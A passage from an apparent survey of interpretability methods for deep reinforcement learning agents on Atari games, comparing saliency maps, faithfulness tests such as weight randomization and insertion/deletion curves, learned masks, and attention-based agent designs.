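| Yes | Yes | The agent responds to tunnels in general |
| No | No | The interpretation was wrong, but the map may be accurate |
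| No | Yes | The map is missing something that the agent uses |
| Yes | No | The tunnel affects the output, but not by making the agent aim at it |

Atrey and colleagues found that the highlighting didn't follow the tunnel when it was moved, and Foley and colleagues found that their agents didn't aim at new tunnels. If Atrey's A2C agent behaves like Foley's PPO agents, the interpretation that it aims at tunnels was wrong and the saliency map may have been accurate, but nobody ran both tests on the same network. The clearest sign of a bad map would be an agent that aims at the moved tunnel while the heatmap doesn't highlight it, and none of these experiments found that.

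In language processing, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) likewise separates faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) instead traces some failures to users' poor understanding of the model's reasoning. A heatmap of the Breakout tunnel could be faithful and still mislead people, because they see a tunnel and assume the network has a concept of one.

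Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps as an exploratory tool for forming hypotheses, which experiments can then test. This advice holds whether the map is wrong or the viewer misreads it. Saulières still refers readers to their paper for a detailed analysis of how researchers use the maps. Atrey and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that saliency maps can't be trusted to reflect causal relationships between concepts and behaviour. This is reasonable as long as "concepts" means the viewer's concepts, which they acknowledge may be quite different from the network's own. Their experiments don't show that the maps misrepresent which pixels the network depends on.

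### Attention profiles

Beylier and colleagues responded to this criticism by building experiments around the maps. They call each object's average share of the relevance its "attention", though their agents have no attention mechanism, and the full set of shares an *attention profile*. They compute it in two stages. Layer-wise relevance propagation first divides the network's output among the units of the 512-unit layer, and the researchers keep the most relevant units, which together account for 90% of the total. They then trace each unit back to the pixels and add up what each object receives:

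h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ × Rₖ(o),

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k and Rₖ(o) is the relevance that unit k passes back to object o. For instance, if two units have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and pass 0.5 and 0.25 of it to the ball, the ball scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

They trained ten agents each with A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of just the average. All the agents used the same convolutional design. In Breakout, agents trained with every algorithm first shifted their attention from the bricks and on-screen score to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN agents later went back to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, while the bricks' share stayed at about 20% for A2C and PPO agents.

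The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score,

Δr = (score with new colours − normal score) / normal score.

An agent whose score drops from its normal 400 to 20 has a Δr of −0.95. During training, Δr fell to nearly −1 for DQN and QR-DQN, which means they lost almost all their points, while it stayed around 0 for A2C and PPO. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, a control that changed a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any algorithm. QR-DQN normally scored about 400, as A2C and PPO did, so its normal scores would not have revealed its weakness.

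This test is stronger than the interpretations in the survey because the profile predicted which agents would fail and which change would make them fail. The control rules out that any large change to the screen would have had the same effect. But the test compares only a few algorithms, which differ in many ways. The difference in results may arise because DQN has to estimate future points, which depend on how many bricks are left, while a policy only has to pick a move.

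Beylier and colleagues investigated another difference, the *replay buffer*, where DQN and QR-DQN store past experience to reuse in training. They varied its size from 100 to 1,000,000 steps. With large buffers, attention to the bricks rose from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with smaller buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. DQN has to estimate future points whatever the buffer's size, so the need to estimate them can't be the whole explanation. The effect on QR-DQN was weaker, and each setting had only three agents.

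These results don't show what the agents used the bricks for. The agents might have been tracking tunnels, counting the remaining bricks or recognizing memorized arrangements. Recolouring the bricks disrupts all three, so an experiment would have to move or remove some bricks to distinguish between them.

### Pong with two balls

The researchers had more control in a version of Pong that they wrote themselves. It has three variants:

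- The baseline has one ball and the usual rewards, +1 for scoring and −1 for missing.
- The distractor variant adds a second ball that earns nothing.
- The dual variant rewards the second ball differently. The agent gets +1 for hitting it with the paddle and −1 for missing it.

In the dual variant, the second ball earns a reward at every hit, whereas the first earns one only when it gets past the opponent. Across 50 A2C agents per variant, those trained on the dual variant attended more to the second ball, and those trained with the distractor attended more to the first. Beylier and colleagues then tested 20 agents from each variant in 100 trials where they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball that had received more attention. Swapping the balls' colours didn't change the pattern, so it wasn't due to one ball being brighter.

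Agents trained with the distractor still gave it some attention and sometimes went for it. Beylier and colleagues describe this as misallocated attention and an unintended strategy. The agents' behaviour supports this description, but their attention alone would not, because an agent has to look at both balls to tell which one matters. Even a perfect player would probably give the distractor some relevance.

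### What the profiles leave out

Attention profiles also have weaknesses, several of which Beylier and colleagues tested or pointed out. One is that the shares depend on the saliency method. For the custom Pong agents, gradient and blurring maps put more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation put most of it on the objects. Under the other methods, DQN and QR-DQN still favored bricks, but one of these methods, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, also raised the bricks' share for A2C and PPO. The 60% and 20% figures are therefore useful for comparing agents under one method, but mean little as absolute amounts.

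An object's size also affects its share of the saliency. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in their Pong game, the ball's share was much higher even before training, when the network couldn't have learned anything about balls. Using the same fixed frames throughout training doesn't remove this effect when comparing games with objects of different sizes.

The profile also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object and to label its pixels in every frame. If an agent relies on something without a label, the profile won't identify it. Distances and speeds are especially hard to label because they don't belong to any one set of pixels. A profile could show that an Amidar agent responds to an enemy, but not whether it responds to the enemy's distance.

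## How can one measure whether a saliency map is faithful to the network?

Changing the game tests a saliency map and a person's reading of it together, so when an explanation fails, it is hard to tell which was wrong. Nobody knows what the correct map of a trained network looks like, so to test the map alone, researchers have checked for properties that a faithful map should have, such as changing when the network changes. Comparing the map with where human players look wouldn't show whether it is faithful, since the network may rely on other cues.

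### Randomizing the network

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that stays the same when the weights change can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputed the map, then randomized the next layer down as well, and so on until the whole network was random. They also ran a version that randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained.

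They used several measures to compare the maps before and after. Spearman's rank correlation, for example, is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Other measures compare local structure or the direction of edges.

When every weight in an image classifier was randomized, maps made with plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed a lot, but maps from guided backpropagation, and from the finer-grained Grad-CAM variant that uses it, hardly changed. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. On an Atari screen, an edge detector would outline the ball, the paddle and the enemies, which most people expect an agent's saliency map to highlight.

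Methods that multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness gave mixed results. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomization, but the positive and negative scores were scrambled. The rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once when signs were included, but not when they were ignored. Part of the outline comes from the image itself, because a black pixel has a value of zero and scores zero whatever the weights are. This matters for Atari agents too, because most Atari backgrounds are black.

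A saliency map can pass the weight-randomization test and still be wrong. If a perfectly faithful map were inverted, so that the least important pixels scored highest, it would depend on the weights just as much as the original and would pass just as easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that methods with unmodified gradients are sensitive to randomization, but suggests that their maps may change only because random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

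Failing the test is more informative than passing it, though researchers dispute how much a failure shows. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) restates the test's aim in causal terms and argues that the original experiments don't fully establish their conclusions.

### Guided backpropagation on Atari agents

Rosynski and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on guided backpropagation. They compared six gradient-based methods on Breakout and Seaquest agents and judged guided backpropagation the best and most stable. They concluded that the edge-detector criticism doesn't apply to deep reinforcement learning, but their list of experiments doesn't include weight randomization, the test behind that criticism.

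Some evidence suggests that gradient saliency maps are faithful to the network. One Seaquest agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot left and right, and its map showed strong gradients on a fish at that depth but hardly any on fish elsewhere, whereas an edge detector would have marked similar fish alike. The contrast between positive and negative gradients also grew as agents improved, which suggests some dependence on the weights. But the researchers judged the maps by eye, and a map can get stronger with training while still highlighting the same places.

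Their most convincing use of the method was debugging. One agent, whose network estimated state value and advantage in separate streams, scored over 3,000 points in Seaquest despite two programming errors. The maps showed chaotic gradients in the value stream, where the researchers found both errors, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the streams. In another network, no gradient reached the input at all, and replacing the faulty layers fixed the problem, but checking whether any signal gets through a network is easier than identifying which part of the screen matters.

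Grad-CAM passes the randomization test on classifiers, but Rosynski and colleagues found no visible connection between its maps and the action the agent chose. They had expected the maps to highlight the particular fish that the submarine was about to attack or avoid.

### Insertion and deletion curves

If a map ranks pixels correctly, the top-ranked ones should affect the output most. A *deletion* test removes pixels from most to least salient and records the output after each step. An *insertion* test starts with a fully blacked-out or noise-filled image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under its output curve, which for a good map should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

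Suppose an agent's probability of going left is 0.8 on the full screen and 0.2 on a blank one. Divide the screen into four equal parts, containing the ball, the paddle, the bricks and empty background. One map ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse:

| Test and order | 0% of pixels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, ball first | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.675 |
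| Insertion, background first | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, ball first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, background first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.675 |

Each area is the sum of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of the curve's heights at its two ends. The first area is 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 0.675. The map that puts the ball first does better on both tests.

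Like blurring and masking, both tests have the problem of unfamiliar images. Nearly every step produces a screen that the agent never saw in training, and insertion starts from the least familiar one.

### A benchmark on four Atari games

The benchmark by Huber and colleagues applied both kinds of test to maps that alter the image. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and used 1,000 states from each game. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders well and the other two badly. The benchmark covered five methods:

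- *Occlusion Sensitivity* covers one small square at a time with a plain colour and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls.
- *Noise Sensitivity* is Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, applied here to Q-values.
- SARFA scores how far an alteration lowers the chosen action's softmax probability in particular.
- RISE covers the image with many random masks. A pixel scores highly if the Q-value tends to be high when the pixel is visible.
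- LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which patches are visible.

Most of these methods passed the randomization test. LIME's maps kept similar edges after randomization, but probably only because LIME used the same patches each time.

The blurring method was the exception, because randomizing the output layer changed its maps much less than it should have. Replacing the blurs with black circles made little difference. But scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing the squared changes in all the outputs, made the maps far more dependent on the weights.

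Algebra helps explain this. If blurring a spot changes the 512 hidden activations by Δh, and W holds the output layer's weights, then the outputs change by WΔh and the score is ½‖WΔh‖². When the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero, this score is, on average, proportional to ‖Δh‖². The map then shows where blurring disturbs the hidden layer, whether or not that affects the choice of action. This experimentally supports Puri and colleagues' complaint that the blurring score mixes all the actions together.

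### Good states and good actions

For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues had to choose an output to measure. A Q-value reflects both how good the state is and how good the action is, so they measured two things. One was the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value on the full screen. The other was an estimate of its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (the average Q-value over all actions).

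If restoring the score display raises every Q-value equally, for example, the Q-value curve jumps but the advantage stays the same.

They restored 84 pixels at a time, in 84 steps, and used a randomly generated map as a baseline. These are Huber and colleagues' average areas when the starting image was black. For LIME, the table gives the best of three ways of dividing the image into patches:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
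|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
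| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

SARFA had the best advantage score in every game except Breakout, where LIME did. Occlusion and LIME were best for Q-values. Huber and colleagues recommend SARFA for explaining an agent's choice of action, and occlusion or RISE for explaining its estimate of the state's value. Consistent with this, the other methods regularly highlighted the in-game score, which is a good clue to the state's value, but none of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues looked at did.

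The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and ranked the methods using the best ones that took no more than three seconds per map. Covering smaller areas greatly improved occlusion and SARFA, but each map then took 11 or 12 seconds. The researchers also tuned the settings on the insertion test itself, so the scores measure how well each method can do on that test, which may differ from how faithful it is.

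The test rewards a map for finding pixels that raise the Q-value on a black background, even if the resulting Q-value is far too high. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, so an area of 5.65 for Frostbite means that the partly restored screens had, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the full screen. Hiding part of the screen can't improve the agent's prospects that much, so these Q-values must be overestimates.

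Black occlusion is well suited to finding such pixels, because it looks for places where adding black lowers the Q-value. Its scores collapsed when the insertion test started from random noise instead:

| Map | Pac-Man, from black | Pac-Man, from noise | Frostbite, from black | Frostbite, from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 5.65 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | 0.50 | 3.54 |
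| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

In the insertion tests on Q-values, occlusion with the wrong colour did worse than a random map. Blurring was supposed to avoid this dependence on colour, but SARFA with blurs also did well when these tests started from noise and poorly when they started from black. When the test used the advantage instead and started from noise, a random map beat all the original methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. An insertion score therefore measures how well a map predicts the effect of one particular kind of damage to the image. Huber and colleagues left out the deletion test because it is even closer than insertion to how these maps are made.

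### Should an explanation preserve the action or the reward?

All of these tests measure whether a map identifies what drives the network's output. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that this is the wrong target, because agents learn to collect reward and actions are only a means to it. For example, steering a car left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid the same collision and earn the same reward. A map that has to account for the exact angle may highlight details that don't affect the outcome.

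Their alternative trains a second network to produce a mask, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. They multiply the screen by the mask and give the result to the original agent, whose weights stay fixed. If the agent earns reward r from the full screen and r′ from the masked one, the mask network is trained to maximize

−(r − r′)² − α × (the sum of the mask's values).

The last term keeps the mask small. No gradient can pass through the game from reward to action, so the mask network learns by reinforcement learning too.

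Yang and colleagues tested the idea in Duckietown, a driving simulator. Masks trained to preserve actions highlighted the left and right white lines and the middle yellow line. Masks trained to preserve reward mostly highlighted the right line. The researchers then removed each line in turn. The agent drove about as well as before without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line, and much worse without the right line.

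This is good evidence that the agent can do without the yellow line. The action-based map may still be right, because the line could have affected the exact steering without affecting the score. In another test, the actions chosen from masked and unmasked screens matched less closely on roads without the yellow line, and more closely on roads with extra yellow lines. The line therefore probably affects steering, though the test didn't measure this directly. Yang and colleagues concede that action-based maps help people predict what an agent will do, and they hope the two kinds of map will complement each other. The action is a better target than reward for judging whether a map is faithful to the network, because reward also depends on how the game responds.

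They also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line, and the action-based map still highlighted that line. They took this as proof that the highlight was false, since the line was absent from training. But a network can respond to features that were absent from its training, which is why altered images are a problem.

Reward is a weak guide in many Atari games as well. By the group's own count, only 1.4% of steps in Pong and 4.4% in Breakout bring any reward, so at most moments a good move and a bad one both earn zero. A version of the method that compares rewards over several steps reduces this problem. On three Atari games, the agent's scores with only the masked screen were similar for both kinds of mask:

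| Game | Reward-based mask | Action-based mask | Blurring | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Both masks are trained in a way that prepares them for this kind of test, whereas blurring and gradients score pixels one area at a time and were not designed to produce a playable screen.

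### VisionMask

VisionMask's masks are also learned, but they are meant to preserve the agent's action. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) train a network that produces a separate mask for each possible action. With the chosen action's mask applied, the agent should still choose that action, and no other mask should make that action as likely. When the mask is inverted, so that the agent sees only what was hidden, all actions should become equally likely. Another loss term limits the mask's size.

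They compared it with five other methods in six environments, including three Atari games. One of the five, Explainer, learns masks for image classifiers. "Same action" is how often the agent makes the same choice from the masked screen, and all the figures are percentages:

| Method | Pac-Man: same action | Insertion | Deletion | Seaquest: same action | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
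| VisionMask | 98.7 | 62.8 | 17.0 | 99.6 | 34.3 | 6.4 |
| Explainer | 97.6 | 59.2 | 19.6 | 95.3 | 30.0 | 13.4 |
| RISE | 92.6 | 45.7 | 26.2 | 92.0 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| LIME | 84.5 | 37.7 | 32.7 | 90.1 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| SARFA | 42.4 | 15.6 | 18.8 | 44.8 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| Blurring | 46.1 | 14.2 | 39.1 | 44.6 | 7.9 | 14.4 |

VisionMask scored best on all three measures in every environment, except that RISE did slightly better on deletion in Super Mario Bros. In the driving simulator Highway, its lead was tiny, with a same-action rate of 98.1% against SARFA's 97.6%.

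A high "same action" score shows that the pixels a mask leaves visible are enough to produce the agent's action, which is weaker than showing that they produced it on the full screen. A mask that hides nothing would score 100%, and RISE did well with maps that spread saliency almost evenly over the screen. VisionMask's maps were more selective, but its training directly rewards masks that preserve the action. Its mask network also receives the whole screen, so it could learn mask shapes that push the agent towards the right action without showing what the agent normally relies on.

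Here too, the score depended on how hidden pixels were filled in. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask's insertion score was 67.5 with the game's background colour and 51.7 with black.

Zuo and colleagues also removed some of the highlighted objects from the screen. Mario's chosen move changed from "left" to "jump right" when the piranha plant was removed, and the Seaquest submarine no longer fired when the shark behind it was removed. These few examples are easier to interpret than a score, because each one removes a recognizable object, which should change the agent's behaviour if the map is faithful.

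### A console with a known mechanism

None of these tests compares a map with the right answer, but *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents a system where the right answer is available. It rebuilds the Atari 2600 console as a program that gradients can pass through, with versions in two programming languages. Both versions matched a reference emulator on all 64 games tested, with every byte of memory and every pixel the same in every frame.

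A console works in discrete steps, which normally have no useful gradients. If a program either jumps to another instruction or doesn't, a tiny change to its input usually changes nothing. Maier and colleagues therefore pair such hard steps with smooth approximations:

output = soft + stop(hard − soft).

"Stop" means that the software treats the bracket as a constant when it computes gradients. The soft terms cancel in the output, so the console behaves exactly like the original, but the gradient comes from the smooth version. This gradient is a substitute for the true derivative, which is zero or undefined at such steps.

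Space Invaders shows why a known mechanism is useful. The joystick moves the player's cannon, but the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so the ordinary gradient from joystick to screen is exactly zero. A gradient map would show the joystick having no effect on the picture, and anyone who knows the console can see that this is wrong. After Maier and colleagues added a smooth approximation of the position, all the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement also gave the correct controls, with equal and opposite values for right and left and zero for up and down.

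Researchers could use the console to test attribution methods on questions such as which byte of memory determines a pixel's colour. If a method gets these wrong, they have good reason to doubt it elsewhere. But the test relies on knowing how the console draws the screen, which doesn't reveal how the agent chooses a move from it. A method that traced every pixel to the right byte could still fail on a DQN, because the network's millions of learned weights work quite differently from a processor's instructions. The correct map for the DQN would also still be unknown. Maier and colleagues have not yet ranked any attribution methods or studied a trained agent.

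## Does building attention into the agent give a better explanation?

Researchers can't check a saliency map of a trained network against a known correct one, so some redesigned the agent. Their networks compute a map of attention weights over the screen as part of each decision, and use it to pass on some parts of the image and suppress others. Saliency methods applied after training have to estimate which regions mattered. Attention weights can be read directly because the network used them in its computation, but it is less clear how much of the decision they explain.

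An early example, *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2015), added attention to DQN and beat the original on some of the five Atari games tested. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) took the idea much further.

### Queries, keys and values

Their agent processes each frame in six steps:

1. Convolutional layers and a recurrent layer, which has a memory, turn the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 positions with 128 numbers at each. Eight of these numbers form the position's *key* and the other 120 form its *value*.
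2. The network appends 64 more numbers to both the key and the value. These depend only on the position and never change, so they work as coordinates. Each is a product of two waves, such as cos(πui/h) × cos(πvj/w) for row i and column j of a grid with h rows and w columns, where u and v set the frequencies.
3. A second recurrent network, an LSTM, produces four *queries* from its memory of the previous step. A query has 72 numbers, as many as a key with its coordinates.
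4. The network takes the dot product of a query q with the key kᵢ at every position i, and softmax turns the 540 results into weights that add up to 1. These weights are the attention map: wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ).
5. It multiplies each position's value vᵢ by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the *answer* a = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.
6. The four answers and the four queries go back into the LSTM, along with the last action and reward. The LSTM's output determines the policy and the value estimate.

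Each query, with its map and answer, is called a *head*.

For a tiny example, take a screen with only three positions. Each key contains one number for how much the position looks like an enemy and one coordinate. Each value contains an object's speed and the same coordinate. The query is (2, 0):

| Position | Key | Value | Dot product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left: enemy | (2, −1) | (3, −1) | 4 | 0.965 |
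| Middle: player | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.018 |
| Right: empty water | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.018 |

The answer is (2.89, −0.95), which means something fast on the left. This query finds an enemy at any position because it doesn't use the coordinates. The query (0, 4) uses only the coordinates, so it puts 98% of the weight on the right-hand position, whatever is there. Mott and colleagues call the two parts of a query "what" and "where", and a query can combine them.

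If a second, identical enemy appears on the right, the query (2, 0) gives each enemy a weight of about 0.495. The coordinate in the answer is then 0, the player's position. Using 64 coordinates instead of one makes such mix-ups less likely, but summing over the whole screen still pushes the network to keep its maps concentrated.

### What the heads appeared to track

Mott and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games and measured scores on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The median score was 407% for the agent with attention, 285% for a network with neither attention nor an LSTM, and 45% for one with an LSTM but no attention. Results varied widely between games. In Seaquest, the attention agent scored 547% and the network with neither feature scored 9%, but in Chopper Command they scored 12% and 5,885%. Both comparison networks also had deeper convolutional layers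 of a different design. The scores therefore show that an agent with attention can play very well, but not that attention is the reason.

A closer comparison kept the design and changed only the source of the attention weights. With fixed queries, the median score over seven games fell from 541% to 275%. The paper reports drops in six of the seven games, but its table shows only five. Scores in Enduro were nearly equal, and in Seaquest the fixed queries did far better (1,436% against 28%).

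In videos of the agents, the heads mostly highlighted the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. Three patterns were more surprising:

- In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, a head swept along the corridors ahead of the player, which the researchers interpreted as planning.
- In Breakout and Space Invaders, heads highlighted a spot some distance from the player, and the agent moved when a ball or bullet crossed it. The researchers call these spots "trip wires".
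- In Enduro, one head scanned the horizon for cars and then followed them, while another stayed on the road just in front of the player.

The trip wires show an advantage of attention maps over blurring maps. Blurring an empty patch of screen changes nothing, so a blurring map can't reveal that an agent is checking whether the patch is empty.

However, these interpretations came from observation, as did most of the claims in Atrey and colleagues' survey. The researchers did run one relevant test, in which they pasted an extra fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where fish never appeared in training. The agent highlighted the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish wasn't part of the game, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is good evidence that the agent responds to fish and isn't just repeating a memorized routine, although it is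 a single example.

The planning interpretation is weaker. When Mott and colleagues made blurring maps of the same Ms. Pac-Man agent, the policy depended mostly on the area right around Pac-Man. The attention head that focused further ahead matched the map for the value estimate, which isn't used to choose moves after training. That head may help predict points more than it helps choose a route, though its output also enters the LSTM's memory and could affect later moves.

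### What the weights leave out

Softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero, so every position can affect a head's answer. Mott and colleagues tested whether the many small weights mattered by deleting every weight below 10% of the map's maximum and rescaling the rest. The agents then achieved 88% of their original score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 98% in Space Invaders and 116% in Seaquest, all within about one standard error of no change. So the bright areas contain most of what these agents take from the grid at each step.

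But the information the network takes from a position can come from elsewhere on the screen. The layer sizes imply that each value draws on a patch of 36 by 36 pixels in the current frame. The recurrent layer also mixes neighbouring positions at every step, which widens the patch by 8 pixels on each side for each step back in time. For a frame ten steps ago, the patch is up to 196 pixels across, wider than the 160-pixel screen. The value at a bright spot next to the player could therefore contain information about an enemy that was far away a moment earlier.

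The weights also don't show what the agent does with the information. In the three-position example, the attention map would be the same whether the LSTM responded to the answer by moving left to attack the enemy or right to escape it. It would also be the same if the LSTM ignored the enemy's speed and used only its location. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not give a complete explanation.

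### Other designs and their cost

Many other agents keep the grid of features and scale each position up or down. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) added a small module called FLS between the convolutional and fully connected layers of DQN's network design. The module computes a positive number for each position and multiplies the features there by it.

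They trained two versions with PPO. Sparse FLS keeps DQN's convolutional layers. Dense FLS uses layers that see smaller patches, for sharper maps, and sums over all positions to save memory. They also retrained a module from Yang, Bai and colleagues (2018), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, who had built it into Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. The average scores were:

| Game | No attention | Sparse FLS | Dense FLS | Yang, Bai and colleagues' module |
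|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 | 583 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 | 605 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 | 3,851 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 | 3,943 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 | 1,670 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 | 2,562 |

Sparse FLS did not lower the score, but its maps were coarse. Its Space Invaders average is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 13,230. Dense FLS produced crisp maps but usually played worse. The summing is probably part of the reason, since adding it to Sparse FLS lowered the score in all six games. Without coordinates like Mott and colleagues', summing discards information about where things are. The scores in the last column may understate how well the original module can perform, because Yang, Bai and colleagues designed it for a different training algorithm.

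Scaled features are harder to interpret than they look, because the next layer has separate weights for every position and can undo the scaling. For example, if the ball and another position are equally active, the ball with an attention of 0.2 and a weight of 10 contributes twice as much as the other position with an attention of 1 and a weight of 1.

In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) gave an A3C agent two masks of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the policy and one for the value estimate, to avoid confusing what drives each output. The best of five training runs averaged 5,314 with the masks and 4,573 without them in Ms. Pac-Man, and 6,702 with them and 2,728 without them in Seaquest. The masks slightly lowered the score in Breakout and BeamRider.

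Itaya and colleagues tested the policy mask by replacing each mask value M with 1 − M. Average scores fell by more than 90% in all six games. The drop shows that the agent depends on its mask, but an inverted mask also gives the later layers activations unlike any in training, which could ruin play by itself. A shuffled mask would have been a useful control. Mott and colleagues' cutoff is a more informative test because it removes only what the map marks as unimportant.

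Itaya and colleagues also pasted a full oxygen gauge into the Seaquest image while the submarine was rising for air. Two frames later the submarine was diving again, so the gauge affected its behaviour. Yet the policy mask had stopped highlighting the gauge as soon as it was full. This may be because a dark mask also influences the agent's action. If a bright gauge region makes the agent surface, then darkening it lets the agent dive, and a viewer looking for bright areas would miss the cause.

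In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018), attention applies to learned keys rather than screen positions. The network compares its summary of the whole screen with 20 keys for each action. Each key has a fixed value between −25 and 25, and the action's Q-value is the average of these values, weighted by how well each key matches the summary. A decoder turns each key into an image meant to show, for example, the kind of screen where moving right has a Q-value of 25.

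The Ms. Pac-Man images showed yellow blobs in many places, apparently memorized positions of Pac-Man, which led to the extra-pellet test described earlier. Annasamy and Sycara also chose moves by comparing the screen directly with the decoded images. These moves matched the agent's own at most 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random choice, so the images explain only a small part of its behaviour. Training took about twice as long as for an ordinary agent, and giving more weight to clear images roughly halved the Ms. Pac-Man score.

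Researchers are still working on built-in designs. For example, *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025) adds an interpretable feature extractor to a data-efficient version of Rainbow.

### Masks for agents that are already trained

All these designs require training a new agent, which is no help to someone who wants to understand an existing one. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, freeze a trained agent and train a second network to mask its input. If f(s) is the agent's output for screen s, and m(s) is the mask, the second network minimizes

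½‖f(m(s) × s) − f(s)‖² + α × (the sum of the mask's values).

The first term keeps the agent's action the same, and α again sets how strongly training favours a small mask. In Duckietown, raising α narrowed the mask from whole lane markings to their inner edges and the parts nearest the car.

The agent earned more reward with the mask than without it on nine of ten Duckietown maps. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the mask keeps what matters for the task. It probably does, but an explanation of an agent should also account for its mistakes. The mask removes some of them, so the masked agent drives slightly better than the one being explained.

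On an unfamiliar corner, the mask drifted from the white line to the grass and a lake, and the car got stuck. The researchers concluded that the agent's attention had shifted. But the mask network had not been trained on such a corner either, so the mask could have been wrong about what the agent was attending to.

*Visual Explanation of Deep Q-Network for Robot Navigation by Fine-tuning Attention Branch* (2022) adds an attention branch to a trained DQN and trains the branch to predict the DQN's chosen action. The DQN performs as well as before, but the branch's attention map may show how the branch predicts the action rather than how the DQN chose it.

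### Comparisons with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with Atari-HEAD, a dataset of where people looked while playing, and found no clear winner among the designs. They write that every model did better than chance, but on one of their measures Dense FLS did worse than chance in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. In Breakout, Sparse FLS had the highest game score of the five designs compared, but the lowest agreement with human gaze on two of the three measures.

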